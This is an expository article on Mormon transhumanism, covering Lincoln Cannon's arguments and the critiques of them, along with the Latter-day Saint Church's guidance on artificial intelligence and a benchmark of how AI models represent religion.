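# The Mormon Transhumanist Association and Latter-day Saint thought on artificial intelligence

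## The doctrine of becoming like God and its transhumanist reading

Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, most of whom are Latter-day Saints, believe that humans should use technology to help one another become like God. Transhumanism more broadly is the view that people should use technology ethically to extend human abilities, including lifespan and intelligence. The association combines that view with the teachings of Joseph Smith, who founded a Christian movement in New York State in 1830 and led it until a mob killed him in 1844. The association does not speak for The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest denomination descended from that movement.

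The association's case starts from doctrines that most other Christians reject: that God has a body and was once a man, that matter and the human self had no beginning, and that people can grow into gods. Latter-day Saints find these doctrines in Smith's sermons and in the scriptures he introduced alongside the Bible. He presented the Book of Mormon as his translation of an ancient American record. The Doctrine and Covenants collects revelations, most of them his, and the books of Moses and Abraham retell the creation.

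### What Joseph Smith taught

Smith brought most of these ideas together in April 1844, in a funeral sermon for his friend King Follett at a Church conference in Nauvoo, Illinois. In *The King Follett Sermon*, which the Church's magazine reprinted in 1971, he announced that "God himself was once as we are now, and is an exalted man". He taught that the Father had lived on an earth, as Jesus later did, and had advanced from there. Smith told his listeners that they would have to learn to be gods too, by small degrees, as one climbs a ladder, and that much of this learning would come after death. Latter-day Saints call this growth eternal progression and its goal exaltation. The older Christian word for becoming like God is theosis.

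Smith also denied that God made the world out of nothing. He argued that the Hebrew verb in Genesis means to organize, as a builder organizes materials into a ship, and that God's materials had always existed. He said the same of the human mind, comparing it to a ring he took from his finger, which had no beginning or end unless it was cut. God, he said, "never had the power to create the spirit of man at all". Smith taught that God found himself among other intelligences, was greater than they were, and set up laws so that they could advance as he had. *Discourse, 7 April 1844, as Reported by William Clayton*, in the Joseph Smith Papers, describes the mind of man as "coequal with God himself". Clayton was one of four men who took notes on the sermon. The 1971 reprint adds "co-eternal" in brackets after "coequal", which changes the claim from one about rank to one about age.

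If nobody created the human self, it is unclear how God is its father. Latter-day Saints answer that he gave spirit bodies to intelligences, making them his spirit children, who later came to earth to gain physical bodies. Their view of what an intelligence was before that has changed. James E. Faulconer, in *The King Follett Discourse*, finds that most nineteenth-century Latter-day Saints thought of it as raw material from which God formed individuals. By the 1960s many, perhaps most, believed that each intelligence had always been an individual. Cannon, the association's best-known thinker, has since extended the idea of spirit children to AI, and the two views of intelligence have different implications for that extension.

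Before the earth existed, the spirit children met in a council in heaven. In Smith's telling, Jesus said that some souls would be lost, the devil offered to save them all, and the council voted for Jesus. The devil rebelled and fell with his followers. Latter-day Saints call this conflict the war in heaven. They believe it was over moral agency, the capacity to choose between good and evil and to answer for the choice, because a plan that saved everyone would have taken that choice away.

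### What the Church teaches today

Smith's sermon is famous among Latter-day Saints, but the Church has never made it scripture. Early in the twentieth century, Church leaders doubted the accuracy of the text and kept it out of the official *History of the Church*, which did not include it until 1950. Faulconer describes a slow change of emphasis since then, clearest in how members use a couplet by Lorenzo Snow, the Church's fifth president. Speakers quote the whole couplet, "As man now is, God once was: As God now is ..." but then discuss only what humans may become.

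The Church teaches in its essay *Becoming Like God* that all people are children of God in a full sense and can come to share his kind of life. It points to early Christian writers such as Irenaeus and Clement of Alexandria, who spoke of humans becoming divine, and to Eastern Orthodoxy, where theosis is still central. About God's own past, it says that little has been revealed "and consequently little is taught". Gordon B. Hinckley, then the Church's president, told a reporter in 1997 that the matter was deep theology "that we don't know very much about". The Church has not withdrawn the teaching about God's past, though, and repeated it in its manuals for adult classes in 1998 and 2008.

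The essay also distinguishes immortality from exaltation, a difference central to the argument over technology. The Church teaches that everyone, just or unjust, will be resurrected with an immortal body. Exaltation comes only to those who have faith in Christ, repent, receive baptism and the other ordinances (the Church's saving rituals), and keep their covenants. Both depend on the Atonement, Christ's suffering and death on behalf of humanity. The Church adds that people will always worship God as their Father, however far they progress.

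### The association

Lincoln Cannon, a software engineer who also has a degree in philosophy, co-founded the association in March 2006 and was its president until 2016. His *Brief History of the Mormon Transhumanist Association* reports fourteen members when the association adopted its constitution that May and 631 in 2016. Carl Youngblood, another co-founder, has been president since 2021. His *MTA Year-End Report* for 2025 gives no membership figure but describes monthly meetings in Provo, Utah, a branch in Africa, a transhumanist congress in Ivory Coast, and a talk he gave at a conference in the Church's office building in Salt Lake City.

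The association's constitution contains two statements of belief. Secular transhumanists wrote the Transhumanist Declaration in the 1990s, and the association wrote its own Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation, which it amended in 2016. In *Mormon Transhumanism and the Church*, Cannon (2024) writes that the association exists to promote both. He adds that it has no formal relationship with the Church and does not want to become a church itself, and that most of its members also belong to the Church.

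Not all members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association believe in God. Gregory L. Smith (2018), in *What is Mormon Transhumanism? And is it Mormon?*, cites the association's 2014 survey, in which 59 percent of respondents were believers, 21 percent agnostics and 13 percent atheists. He asks in what sense such a group is Mormon. About 14 percent of members answered, or fewer than seventy people by Cannon's membership figure for that year, so the survey is weak evidence of what the other members believe.

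### Resurrection as something people do

Cannon gives his fullest account of theosis in a book chapter, *Mormon Transhumanism*. He argues that humanity should learn how to be God, meaning a God who raises others up rather than one who rises above them. The Church would accept much of that, but Cannon departs from ordinary Latter-day Saint teaching on who makes people like God and by what means.

In Cannon's account, God works only through law. A miracle is an event that people cannot yet explain, and God's knowledge of how to bring it about is a kind of technology. Because everything is material, including minds, such knowledge could in principle extend to every part of a person. Cannon also discusses two promised changes to the body: transfiguration, which makes the living immortal, and resurrection, which restores the dead. According to his *Exploring the Mormon Mandate to Transhumanism*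 (2015), Joseph Smith and his successor Brigham Young both taught that humans would one day perform these changes for each other as ordinances. Latter-day Saints already receive baptism on behalf of the dead, which Cannon treats as a rehearsal for these future ordinances.

The chapter includes a story of how this might happen. In it, medicine restores vigor to the old, and engineers learn to copy and restore the contents of a brain, which ends "death as we know it". Doctors revive people whose bodies had been frozen, and computers reconstruct the past from the traces it left, in enough detail to recover the dead one by one. Cannon calls such stories myths and visions and says they are certain to be wrong somewhere, but he holds firmly to the aim behind them. "Immortality is physical", he writes in a short piece, *Mormonism Mandates Transhumanism*, and he expects people to go on living in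 better bodies.

This view depends on the teaching that God was once mortal, which is the part of the doctrine the Church now says least about. If God became God by learning, his children can do the same, and Cannon adds that God's becoming God "was not the first time". Cannon's formal argument is more careful because it requires only the part of the doctrine about humanity's future.

### The mandate argument

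Cannon claims that nobody can be a Mormon without being a transhumanist, at least implicitly. He concedes that this is controversial and supports the claim with four premises, citing several scriptures for each. The premises follow, with one scripture for each.

- M1: God commands people to use the means he has ordained when they take part in his work. (In Alma 60 a general, Captain Moroni, rebukes his government for expecting God to rescue it while it leaves the means he has provided unused.)
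- M2: Science and technology are among those means. (In 1 Nephi 17 God commands Nephi to build a ship to save his family.)
- M3: God's work is to "help each other attain Godhood". (In Moses 1:39 God describes his work as bringing about human immortality and eternal life.)
- M4: A glorified immortal body is an essential attribute of godhood. (According to Doctrine and Covenants 130:22, God's body is as tangible as a human one.)

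Cannon uses M1 and M2 to deduce M5, that God commands people to use science and technology in his work. He combines M3 and M5 to get M6, that people are to use science and technology to help each other attain godhood. From M4 and M6 he deduces M7, that they are to use science and technology to help each other attain glorified immortal bodies. He says M7 describes the transhumanist project and concludes that Mormonism mandates transhumanism. He holds that the deductions must be true if the premises are.

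They need not be. M5 follows only if M1 means that people must use every ordained means. If M1 means only that they must not sit idle when God has given them something to work with, which is a natural reading of Captain Moroni, they could obey it without using any particular technology. The step to M7 fails on either reading. Suppose a hospital orders its staff to use computers in getting patients home well. Patients who go home well have beating hearts, but the staff need not use computers to keep those hearts beating, since most hearts need no help and a surgeon may do better with the rest. Similarly, a command to use technology in God's work does not settle which parts of the work should be done with technology, or whether someone else has already done the part in question.

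The argument needs the further premise that God has left the making of immortal bodies at least partly to humans with tools. The words "each other" in M3 hint at this, but in Moses 1:39 God is speaking of his own work. Cannon has better evidence outside the syllogism, where he cites Jesus' command to his disciples to raise the dead and the statements by Smith and Young about ordinances. These give humans a role in resurrection, but not through engineering, because the disciples had no advanced technology and a priest can perform an ordinance without it.

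### The critique in *Interpreter*

The most detailed Latter-day Saint reply to the argument is Gregory Smith's article in volume 29 of *Interpreter*, a journal of Latter-day Saint scholarship. Smith, a Canadian family physician, wrote for himself, not for the Church. According to Patheos' *What is Mormon Transhumanism?*, which describes how the article came about, several people at the journal had deep concerns about the movement and wanted a critic's article to run beside a favorable one. Smith criticizes an earlier version of Cannon's chapter, *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?* (2015), which has the same four premises.

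Cannon replied directly in a comment under the article on July 8, 2018. He called the article "a mischaracterization" and linked to his original paper, but did not name an error. He addresses several of the same objections in two essays that do not mention Gregory Smith. He first published one of them three years before the critique.

Gregory Smith first objects to Cannon's use of scripture. Captain Moroni was talking about deliverance from an enemy army, but Cannon's paraphrase has God "save" people, which shifts the meaning from war to salvation. Nephi built his ship on God's explicit order and, by his own account, not "after the manner of men". These objections to the quotations are fair, but they weaken the premises less than Smith supposes. He says that none of the four premises reflects Latter-day Saint doctrine, yet in a note he calls M4 uncontroversial, and he grants that M6 is true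 in an everyday sense, since printing presses spread scripture and airliners carry apostles. M7, which concerns the body, remains in dispute.

The Church ordinarily teaches that Christ has already secured a resurrection for everyone, which supports his argument that immortality is "a done deal" and research toward it is unnecessary. Cannon had answered this argument in 2015 by comparing resurrection to missionary work. Latter-day Saints believe that everyone will hear the gospel, and they still send out missionaries. A promise that something will happen to everyone does not settle who will bring it about. The comparison shows that human help with the resurrection would not contradict the promise, but it does not establish a mandate to help. Latter-day Saints have plain commands to do missionary work, whereas Cannon has to infer a command to pursue resurrection through technology.

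Another objection concerns which technologies God wants. Gregory Smith imagines a device that controls the brain so that its wearer cannot sin. God does not want people to sin, so under M5 the device might seem to be a means God ordained, but it would do what the devil proposed at the council in heaven. Cannon speaks of the "ethical" use of technology, and in 2024 he repeated that humanity will destroy itself unless it uses its tools with compassion. But none of the premises from M1 to M4 includes that limit, and without it the argument gives no basis for distinguishing the device from a vaccine.

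Cannon and the critic Gregory Smith also disagree about what is wrong with human beings. Smith believes the problem is a fallen will, which changes only when a person yields to the Holy Spirit through the Atonement, so a better memory or a longer life would not change it. He agrees that people should console and heal as Jesus did, but says they cannot take on Christ's role because Christ's saving act was unique. Cannon replies that people take part in the Atonement by forgiving, repenting and reconciling with others. He sees technology as one form of grace, not a substitute for it.

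Gregory Smith objects to Cannon's statement that God's children presented two plans at the council in heaven, one for thriving and one for avoiding suffering. He quotes the apostle Bruce R. McConkie, who wrote in 1953 that "there was only one, and that was the plan of the Father". Modern Church leaders also teach that there was only one plan. Joseph Smith described the council more loosely in a sermon, saying that the devil "laid his plans before the grand council", which then voted. Cannon's account is closer to that sermon than Gregory Smith allows.

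Cannon writes that Latter-day Saint belief fits some forms of physicalism, the view that everything is physical, because all spirit is matter according to Doctrine and Covenants 131:7. Gregory Smith points out that the same passage describes spirit as a finer matter that people will see only when their bodies are purified. If instruments cannot detect this matter, nobody can copy it, and a scan of every neuron would miss the part of the person that leaves at death. Cannon could answer that purified bodies are what he hopes to build. But then people would need purified bodies before they could copy a mind, so copying minds could not be a way to get those bodies.

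A line in the 2015 paper about spiritual experiences becoming "easily reproducible and malleable" troubled Gregory Smith most. Latter-day Saints understand such an experience as a message from the Holy Spirit. Smith writes that a technician who stimulated his hearing until he imagined a friend's voice on the telephone would not have given him a conversation. In the later chapter, Cannon dropped the words about reproducing the experiences but kept "malleable", with a call for careful discernment. The web references in the chapter's notes date from 2016, so he probably made the change before the critique appeared. The change doesn't resolve the difficulty, because if a machine can adjust a person's spiritual feelings, that person still needs a way to tell which of them came from God.

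## The New God Argument, step by step

Cannon's better-known argument, the New God Argument, uses no scripture, whereas the mandate argument can persuade only people who already accept Latter-day Saint scripture. He wrote the New God Argument in 2008 with Joseph West, a founding member of the association, and presented it that August at the Sunstone Symposium, a conference in Salt Lake City. In *Evolution of the New God Argument*, Cannon (2019) recalls an audience of about fifty. Since that presentation, he has numbered versions of the argument like software releases.

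*New God Argument Version 4.0* (Cannon, 2026) presents the current form of the argument. Cannon says it proves that people who trust in humanity's superhuman potential should also trust in something that "may qualify as God", but does not prove that God exists. He adds that atheism may entail distrust in that potential. The argument therefore challenges secular transhumanists, many of whom expect their descendants to have godlike powers but do not believe in God.

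### The premises and conclusions

Cannon defines a superhuman civilization as a descendant of human civilization that is more intelligent than its ancestors in every way. Version 4.0 of the argument has five assumptions and three conclusions.

- Courage Assumption: human civilization probably will not go extinct before it becomes superhuman.
- Alignment Argument: either human civilization probably will go extinct first, or it probably will centralize power once it is superhuman, or superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than humans are now.
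- Decentralization Assumption: once it is superhuman, human civilization probably will decentralize power.
- Compassion Conclusion: superhuman civilizations probably would be more compassionate than humans are now.
- Generalized Simulation Argument: either human civilization probably will go extinct first, or once superhuman it probably will not create many worlds that emulate its evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilization probably created our world.
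- Fecundity Assumption: once it is superhuman, human civilization probably will create many such worlds.
- Creation Conclusion: a superhuman civilization probably created our world.
- God Conclusion: the Compassion Conclusion and the Creation Conclusion are both true.

Both halves of the argument work by elimination. In one half, the Courage Assumption rules out extinction and the Decentralization Assumption rules out a singleton (a single power controlling the whole civilization), leaving compassion. In the other, Courage and Fecundity rule out everything except a created world. Despite their names, the Alignment Argument and the Generalized Simulation Argument are premises here, and Cannon has to defend them separately.

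Cannon says people may have practical or moral reasons to trust that humanity will survive, "even to make it true", though he does not claim to know that it will. This is a sensible way to defend an assumption about the future, because people who expect to survive may work harder to do so. It is less help with a conclusion about the past, because trust cannot affect whether somebody created our world.

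### Bostrom's simulation argument

The creation half rests on an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. As Bostrom (2009) restates it, at least one of three claims is true: (1) almost all civilizations at humanity's level die out before reaching technological maturity, (2) almost all mature civilizations lose interest in simulating their ancestors, or (3) almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

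Let *f* be the fraction of civilizations at humanity's level that survive and simulate their past, and let *N* be the average number of histories each of those civilizations simulates. If a simulated history has about as many people as a real one, the simulated share of all people is *fN*/(*fN* + 1). Suppose only one civilization in a thousand gets that far, but each one simulates a million histories. Then *fN* is 1,000, and about 99.9 percent of people are simulated. With *N* so large, the share can be small only if *f* is tiny, which means that almost every civilization dies out or loses interest in simulating its past. *A patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2011) reports a bug in the original derivation and offers two repairs that both preserve the conclusion.

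Cannon changes Bostrom's argument in two ways. He refers to created worlds in general rather than computer simulations, and the counting works for any kind of created world as long as there are many of them. He also replaces Bostrom's "almost all civilizations" with a claim about what our own civilization will probably do. In his 2022 chapter *Mormon Transhumanism*, Cannon connects the two by arguing that humanity would probably not be the first or only civilization to make such worlds. If humans are going to make many of them, they should expect to be living in one already.

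Bostrom did not draw that conclusion. Thomas points out in *Simulation expectation* that the simulation argument leaves open which of its three claims is true, so it does not show that we are probably simulated. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that in 2005 Bostrom put the probability that we live in a simulation at around 20 percent. Cannon gets a higher figure only by assuming that humanity will survive and will make many worlds. A reader who doubts either assumption can accept Bostrom's argument without concluding that we have a creator.

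### Why decentralized power should bring compassion

Nothing in the simulation argument suggests that the creators are kind, and Cannon does not think that kindness comes with intelligence. In *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis*, Cannon (2015) accepts, with some limits, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For instance, a simple mind cannot have a complex goal, and an intelligent mind that wants to be stupid and can modify itself may not stay intelligent for long. He warns against assuming that the goals of an artificial or posthuman superintelligence will be compatible with ours.

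Cannon therefore finds another source of compassion in how a civilization distributes power. Cannon (2021), in *Why Decentralization Is Essential to Human Thriving*, starts from the premise that every intelligence needs resources, whatever it ultimately wants. If an intelligence can take them without anyone's help or permission, nobody can predict whether it will harm others along the way. If it needs cooperation, it has to plan for that, which makes it easier to predict and to trust. Cannon admits that agents with limited power can still behave immorally, but he answers that "morality is essentially cooperation", so whatever encourages one encourages the other. To critics who say that tribes go to war when a central power collapses, he replies that power in such cases is merely fragmented, and that some of the fragments are themselves centralized.

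The 2022 chapter gives a further reason, based on survival. Cannon expects destructive power to keep growing and spreading to more people. He argues that a civilization in that position will stagnate or destroy itself unless it also becomes more compassionate. A civilization in which millions of people could each destroy a city plausibly would not last long without some strong restraint, but that restraint could be fear of retaliation, close surveillance, or better defenses rather than compassion.

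Cannon says this part of the argument has changed the most. The 2008 version had three "charity arguments". By 2010 he had reduced them to one, which held that posthumans would be benevolent because their power to destroy had grown faster than their power to defend. In *New God Argument Version 3.0*, Cannon (2014) renamed it the Compassion Argument and briefly based it on the idea that posthumans would share the experiences of the beings they created. He returned to destructive capacity in 2015. Later that year, in a version on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he added the word "decentralized", explaining that highly centralized destructive power could, at least in theory, grow without any growth in compassion. In 2019 he replaced destructive capacity with power in general.

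Cannon now describes the older forms as weaker special cases of version 4.0, but one of them gave creators a reason to be kind to the people they create, which version 4.0 does not. According to the 2008 "charity argument from creation," a civilization that creates worlds like its own past will probably treat them as it thinks its own creator should treat it. Decentralized power provides no such reason for kindness, because creators need neither help nor permission from the inhabitants of the worlds they make. A civilization could divide power evenly among its own members and still hold all the power over those worlds. By the reasoning in Cannon's essay on decentralization, their inhabitants would have little reason to trust it.

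### Wójtowicz's critique and Cannon's reply

Marek Wójtowicz, who teaches in the theology faculty of the University of Silesia in Katowice, Poland, published a detailed analysis of the 2022 version in March 2025. *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God* (Wójtowicz, 2025) translates each step into logical notation and then examines the content. Cannon (2025) replied a month later in *Marek Wójtowicz on the New God Argument*, thanking him for the formal work and disputing much of the rest.

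The argument's formal problem is the word "probably". Elimination works only if "superhumanity probably would decentralize" contradicts "superhumanity probably would not". Wójtowicz cites a survey in which people took "probably" to mean anything from 45 to 85 percent. If 45 percent is enough, an event with a 55 percent chance and its opposite with a 45 percent chance are both "probable", and the elimination fails. He concludes that the argument is valid only if "probably" means more than 50 percent. Cannon accepted this and called it "not problematic". Version 4.0 still does not define the word and now relies on it in one more place. The 2022 version assumed that humanity would not go extinct, whereas the Courage Assumption is only that it probably will not.

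Wójtowicz grants that destructive power will grow but finds the step from there to compassion "hardly convincing". He also asks whom superhumans would be compassionate toward: one another, animals, or perhaps artificial intelligence. Version 4.0 answers part of this. It names centralized power as the alternative to compassion and argues that decentralization on a superhuman scale would depend on cooperation "practically indistinguishable from compassion". It does not say who would benefit. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that could not dominate one another agreed on rules for colonizing Africa and invited no African rulers. They cooperated with one another at the expense of people whose cooperation they did not think they needed.

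Some of the difficulty comes from Cannon's definition of compassion, which he gave in the 2022 chapter as the "capacity to refrain from thwarting or to assist with achieving goals". Two nuclear powers that spare each other out of fear have and use that capacity. This definition makes it fairly easy to show that superhumans would be compassionate, but most religious people mean much more when they call God compassionate. Cannon agreed in 2025 that the definition needed more work, and his presentation of version 4.0 does not offer a new one.

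Wójtowicz also objects that the argument contradicts itself by assuming that superhumanity will come from humanity and then concluding that humanity came from superhumanity. The old wording invited this reading, because Cannon had defined superhumanity as a descendant of *Homo sapiens* and then made it the creator of the world in which *Homo sapiens* evolved. He had already complained on the IEET page of "unintended time travel interpretations". In his reply, Cannon describes a "generational recursion" in which superhumanity can exist both before and after us in different instances, much as a person can be both a descendant and an ancestor. This is a good answer, and version 4.0 incorporates it with the wording that "a" superhuman civilization created our world. That civilization could be older than the one humans may become, which also fits the idea of a succession of Gods.

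Such a succession either has no beginning or starts with a civilization that nobody created. If it has a beginning, the first civilization could have followed Cannon's reasoning to a false conclusion. That would not refute him, since he claims only that creation is probable, and most civilizations that reasoned the same way would be right.

The paper's most sweeping objection is that the whole argument is pointless. The argument's first assumption already grants that there will be a superhumanity, and since Cannon identifies superhumanity with God, Wójtowicz sees nothing left to argue for. Cannon did not answer this directly, but it is the weakest of the four objections. Under the 2022 definition, superhumanity counts as God only if it is more compassionate than we are and created our world. Assuming that humanity has a future establishes neither. Version 4.0 assumes even less, because it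 treats that future as only probable.

Wójtowicz is less thorough on the creation half of the argument. He says that it conforms to science fiction more than to scientific method, but he does not discuss Bostrom's counting argument, which does not depend on any particular picture of the future. His stronger point is that the word "God" does not appear in the argument's final conclusion. An atheist could accept that a kindly civilization made our world and still decline to call it God. This was never much of an obstacle for West and Cannon. Bailey (2009), in *Parallels and Convergences*, reproduces an early abstract in which they describe a God who "became God through natural material means" and identify him with the God of Joseph Smith. Cannon has said that he should also set out his reasons in secular terms.

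### How probable the conclusions are

Wójtowicz takes the either/or premises as given when he tests the logic. The Alignment Argument is harder to justify than it looks because it asserts that at least one of three outcomes is individually *probable*: humanity dies out, survives under centralized power, or survives and becomes compassionate. This is stronger than the similar claim that one of the three must happen.

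In an illustrative case, with numbers that neither Cannon nor Wójtowicz proposed, extinction has a probability of 0.40, survival with centralized power 0.35, and survival with compassion 0.25. These add up to 1, so one of the outcomes must occur. Extinction and centralized power are both improbable, in the sense that each has a probability below one half, but compassion is the least likely outcome. Every part of the either/or premise is false even though the list of outcomes is complete, so a reader can agree that there are only three possibilities without agreeing to the premise.

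The example measures all three probabilities from today, but Cannon's phrase "we, as a superhuman civilization" could also mean "supposing that we survive". In that case, the probability of centralized power is 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. Because centralized power is then probable, the either/or premise is true but the Decentralization Assumption is false. Cannon would need numbers that make decentralization more likely than not among survivors. If he had them, and if decentralized power always brought compassion, he could conclude without the three-way premise that superhuman civilizations would probably be compassionate if they existed. The argument would then depend on whether decentralized power does bring compassion. Wójtowicz had likewise reduced this half of the argument to one step, from decentralized destructive capacity to compassion.

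The creation half is stronger in one respect, because created worlds may be so numerous that Cannon does not need most civilizations to survive and make them. In the earlier calculation, one in a thousand was enough. But this helps only if some civilizations succeed where others fail, and the doubt may concern something common to them all, such as whether anyone can make a world with conscious inhabitants. Someone who puts the probability that this is possible at 30 percent cannot consistently put the probability of living in such a world any higher, no matter how many such worlds there would be if it were possible.

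Combining the two halves of Cannon's argument can lower the probability further. The God Conclusion, that compassion is probable and creation is probable, follows from the two conclusions before it. But to reach something that may qualify as God, Cannon needs both to be true together, and in the 2022 chapter he moved from the two separate "probably" claims to a single "compassionate creator". If each claim has a probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so a compassionate creator is improbable even though each claim is probable. The figure could be as high as 0.6 if compassion and creation tend to go together, and as low as 0.2 if they tend to exclude each other.

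The Fecundity Assumption may be incompatible with compassion. A world that emulates human evolutionary history would contain its famines and plagues, and a compassionate civilization might refuse to create one. Cannon replies by drawing on Latter-day Saint theology, which holds that evil is an unavoidable risk of creating beings who can become creators themselves. Secular transhumanists have no particular reason to accept that reply. They can reject the Fecundity Assumption on moral grounds, expect their descendants to be both powerful and kind, and remain atheists.

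## The Church's guidance on AI and what members do with it

The Church's guidance on AI deals with more immediate questions than Cannon's arguments, which concern a civilization that may not exist for a very long time. One such question is whether a member should let a chatbot write a talk for Sunday worship. The guidance has come mostly from two members of the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, the Church's second-highest governing body. David A. Bednar has warned about what AI could do to moral agency, and Gerrit W. Gong has explained most of the practical limits.

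### From staff principles to the Handbook

On March 13, 2024, Gong and another senior leader, John C. Pingree, presented principles for the Church's use of AI to Church employees worldwide. The official text, *Principles for Church Use of Artificial Intelligence*, groups the Church's commitments under four headings.

- Spiritual connection: the Church will use AI "to support and not supplant connection between God and His children", and in ways that uphold its standards.
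- Transparency: people will know when they are dealing with AI, and the Church will credit AI-made content if its origin could mislead anyone.
- Privacy and security: the Church will protect sacred and personal information.
- Accountability: the Church will follow the law and its own policies, and will regularly test what its AI systems produce.

These principles bind the institution, though Pingree said they might help members too. In the Church's news release on the principles (2024), Gong asked for an attitude that is "neither giddy nor alarmist". He also warned employees not to flood members with audio and video just because AI makes them quick to produce. He was particularly worried about deepfakes of Church leaders, whose faces and voices are easy to find in public recordings.

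In January 2024, Bednar told students at Brigham Young University (BYU), which the Church owns, that AI could help them receive "magnificent blessings" or could "diminish and suffocate your moral agency", according to the Church's report of the speech. In a November address to young adults, which the Church reported in *An Apostolic Invitation* (2024), he said AI is "a set of computer equations" that will treat people as objects if they let it, drawing on a Book of Mormon distinction between things that act and things that are acted upon. He added that AI can only "think telestial", a reference to the lowest of the three heavens in Latter-day Saint belief. But LDS Living also quotes him as saying in that address, "We should not be afraid of or attempt to hide from AI."

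Gong gave more specific limits in November 2025 at a conference on Latter-day Saint perspectives on AI. According to the Church-owned Deseret News (2025), he said the Church asks speakers at general conference, its twice-yearly worldwide meeting, not to use AI for first drafts or final versions of their talks. The Church does not use AI-generated images of Heavenly Father or Jesus Christ, and it will not clone its leaders' voices. It generally avoids other AI-generated images and labels any exceptions. It also tries to avoid wording that suggests AI has "emotions, judgment, moral agency, spiritual capacity or divine authority". Gong set no rule for ordinary members' talks, but said people will not grow spiritually if they let AI write their talks.

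A month later the Church added a section on AI, numbered 38.8.47, to its *General Handbook*, the book of policies for leaders and members. *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Church's announcement, presents it as a restatement of what Bednar and Gong had been teaching. Under the new section, reproduced in full on LDS365, a website for Latter-day Saints, members may use AI for "research, editing, translation, and similar tasks", but they should check its output for accuracy. They should not use it to make anything false, misleading, illegal or harmful, and they should not enter confidential Church information into outside tools. Leaders should not rely on it to advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters.

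The Church uses softer wording for talks, lessons, prayers and blessings, saying that AI "cannot replace" the individual work and spiritual guidance behind them. A member who has a chatbot draft a talk goes against the plain sense of this advice but breaks no explicit rule. The Church also does not say in this section whether members may ask a chatbot about their own moral problems, only that AI cannot substitute for relationships with God and other people.

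Even so, few religions could issue comparable guidance. In a discussion among religious leaders, including Gong, the Jewish educator Dodie Katz said that nobody could expect "centralization like that" in Judaism (Deseret News, 2026).

### Why a good talk can still be a loss

Ordinary members give the talks at sacrament meeting, the main weekly Latter-day Saint service. Many are nervous or inexperienced, and a chatbot could probably write a better talk, so it is fair to ask what anyone would lose if members used one.

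Bednar's answer is that preparing a talk is mainly meant to help the speaker become what God intends. "The objective is not merely producing or presenting impressive content", he told young adults in November 2024. In his January speech, he had described people themselves as the result of God's work (Church News, 2024). This view follows from the doctrine of eternal progression. If people are on earth to grow into beings like God, preparing a talk is part of their training, and a finished text does little for someone who skipped the preparation. In an early example from Latter-day Saint scripture, Doctrine and Covenants 9, God tells Oliver Cowdery, who had tried and failed to translate part of the Book of Mormon record, that he should have studied the matter out in his mind instead of merely asking.

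As a further reason, Gong says that AI cannot "generate truth from God" and that the Holy Ghost must be able to confirm whatever the Church says. Bednar also says that AI can never "bear witness of the Father and the Son", however sophisticated it becomes. On this view, an AI-written talk could be accurate and moving but still lack what Latter-day Saints come to hear. People who don't share the Church's beliefs about the Holy Ghost have no reason to accept this argument, but they could accept much of what Bednar says about effort.

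Better AI models will not weaken Bednar's argument about effort, because it does not depend on AI doing anything badly. It applies equally to a talk copied from a book or written by a friend. But it is hard to tell which effort matters. The Church allows members to use AI for research, yet a speaker may learn most from searching the scriptures and very little from polishing the last draft.

Kim B. Clark, a former head of the Church's education system, proposed an AI tutor that would give feedback and set further problems only after students had done their own reading and written their own essays. He compared it to the Liahona, the compass that God gives a prophet's family in the Book of Mormon. His proposal suggests judging a tool by how much thinking it leaves to the student, which fits Bednar's reasoning better than a list of permitted tasks does.

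### The Church as a user of AI

The Church uses AI in its own work. In March 2025 it added an AI search assistant to the online *General Handbook* and advised users to check its answers against the linked passages (Church News, 2025). In November, Gong said every department at headquarters was exploring uses for AI. The Church expects the largest benefits in translation and family history. Family history is religious work for Latter-day Saints, who trace their ancestors partly to perform ordinances for them, and the Church does not object to automating some of it.

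Quentin L. Cook, another apostle, told BYU students in March 2026 to use technology "as a servant, not a master". He also said in the speech that digital tools had helped missionary and temple work grow at an "almost exponential" pace, according to the Church's account (2026). Gong was even more positive when he addressed BYU's faculty on August 24, 2026. The Daily Herald's *We can embrace this opportunity* (2026) reports that he called AI one of the "greatest opportunities" for the university and the Church's other schools. He doubted that teachers could ban AI from classrooms and still expect students to learn to use it. He said students should use it to sharpen their reasoning but should not have it do their work.

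Members have also built tools. Josh Coates, who directs the B. H. Roberts Foundation, created LDSBot, a chatbot that answers questions from scripture, conference talks and the *General Handbook*. By November 2025 it had held about 900,000 conversations. Coates said that over 90 percent of its users were sincerely looking for information, and he thought many were getting preliminary answers before speaking to a Church leader. If he is right, the chatbot leads people toward human advice, as Gong would want, but it is impossible to tell from the conversations alone whether those people went on to talk to anyone.

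### The AllFaith Benchmark

Gong has also pressed AI companies to treat religion more carefully. In Rome in October 2025, he called for a way to evaluate how models portray faiths. In Athens on May 26, 2026, he presented the first evaluation results, from a consortium that BYU leads with Baylor University, the University of Notre Dame and Yeshiva University. Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) reports that he also urged the industry to protect human moral agency and "preserve human ability to pause".

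The consortium's AllFaith Benchmark has three parts. Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) describe the first in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*. They collected 343 everyday questions on matters such as grief, honesty and marriage, many of them from real ChatGPT conversations. They then asked 1,125 Americans to rate ten questions each, from 1 to 5, on whether they would expect religion in the answer. They tested 27 models on the 150 questions where people's expectations and models' answers differed most. An answer scored 1 if it mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader, and 0 otherwise. The average was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

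That figure exaggerates the gap, because the researchers chose questions that showed a mismatch. Across all 343 questions, people's average rating was about 3, which meant "maybe". BYU nevertheless announced that most people expect religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions. The survey asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, not with a chatbot. The scoring may also have been too strict in places. Wingate and colleagues cite a GPT-5.4 answer as an example of silence about religion, although it recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others.

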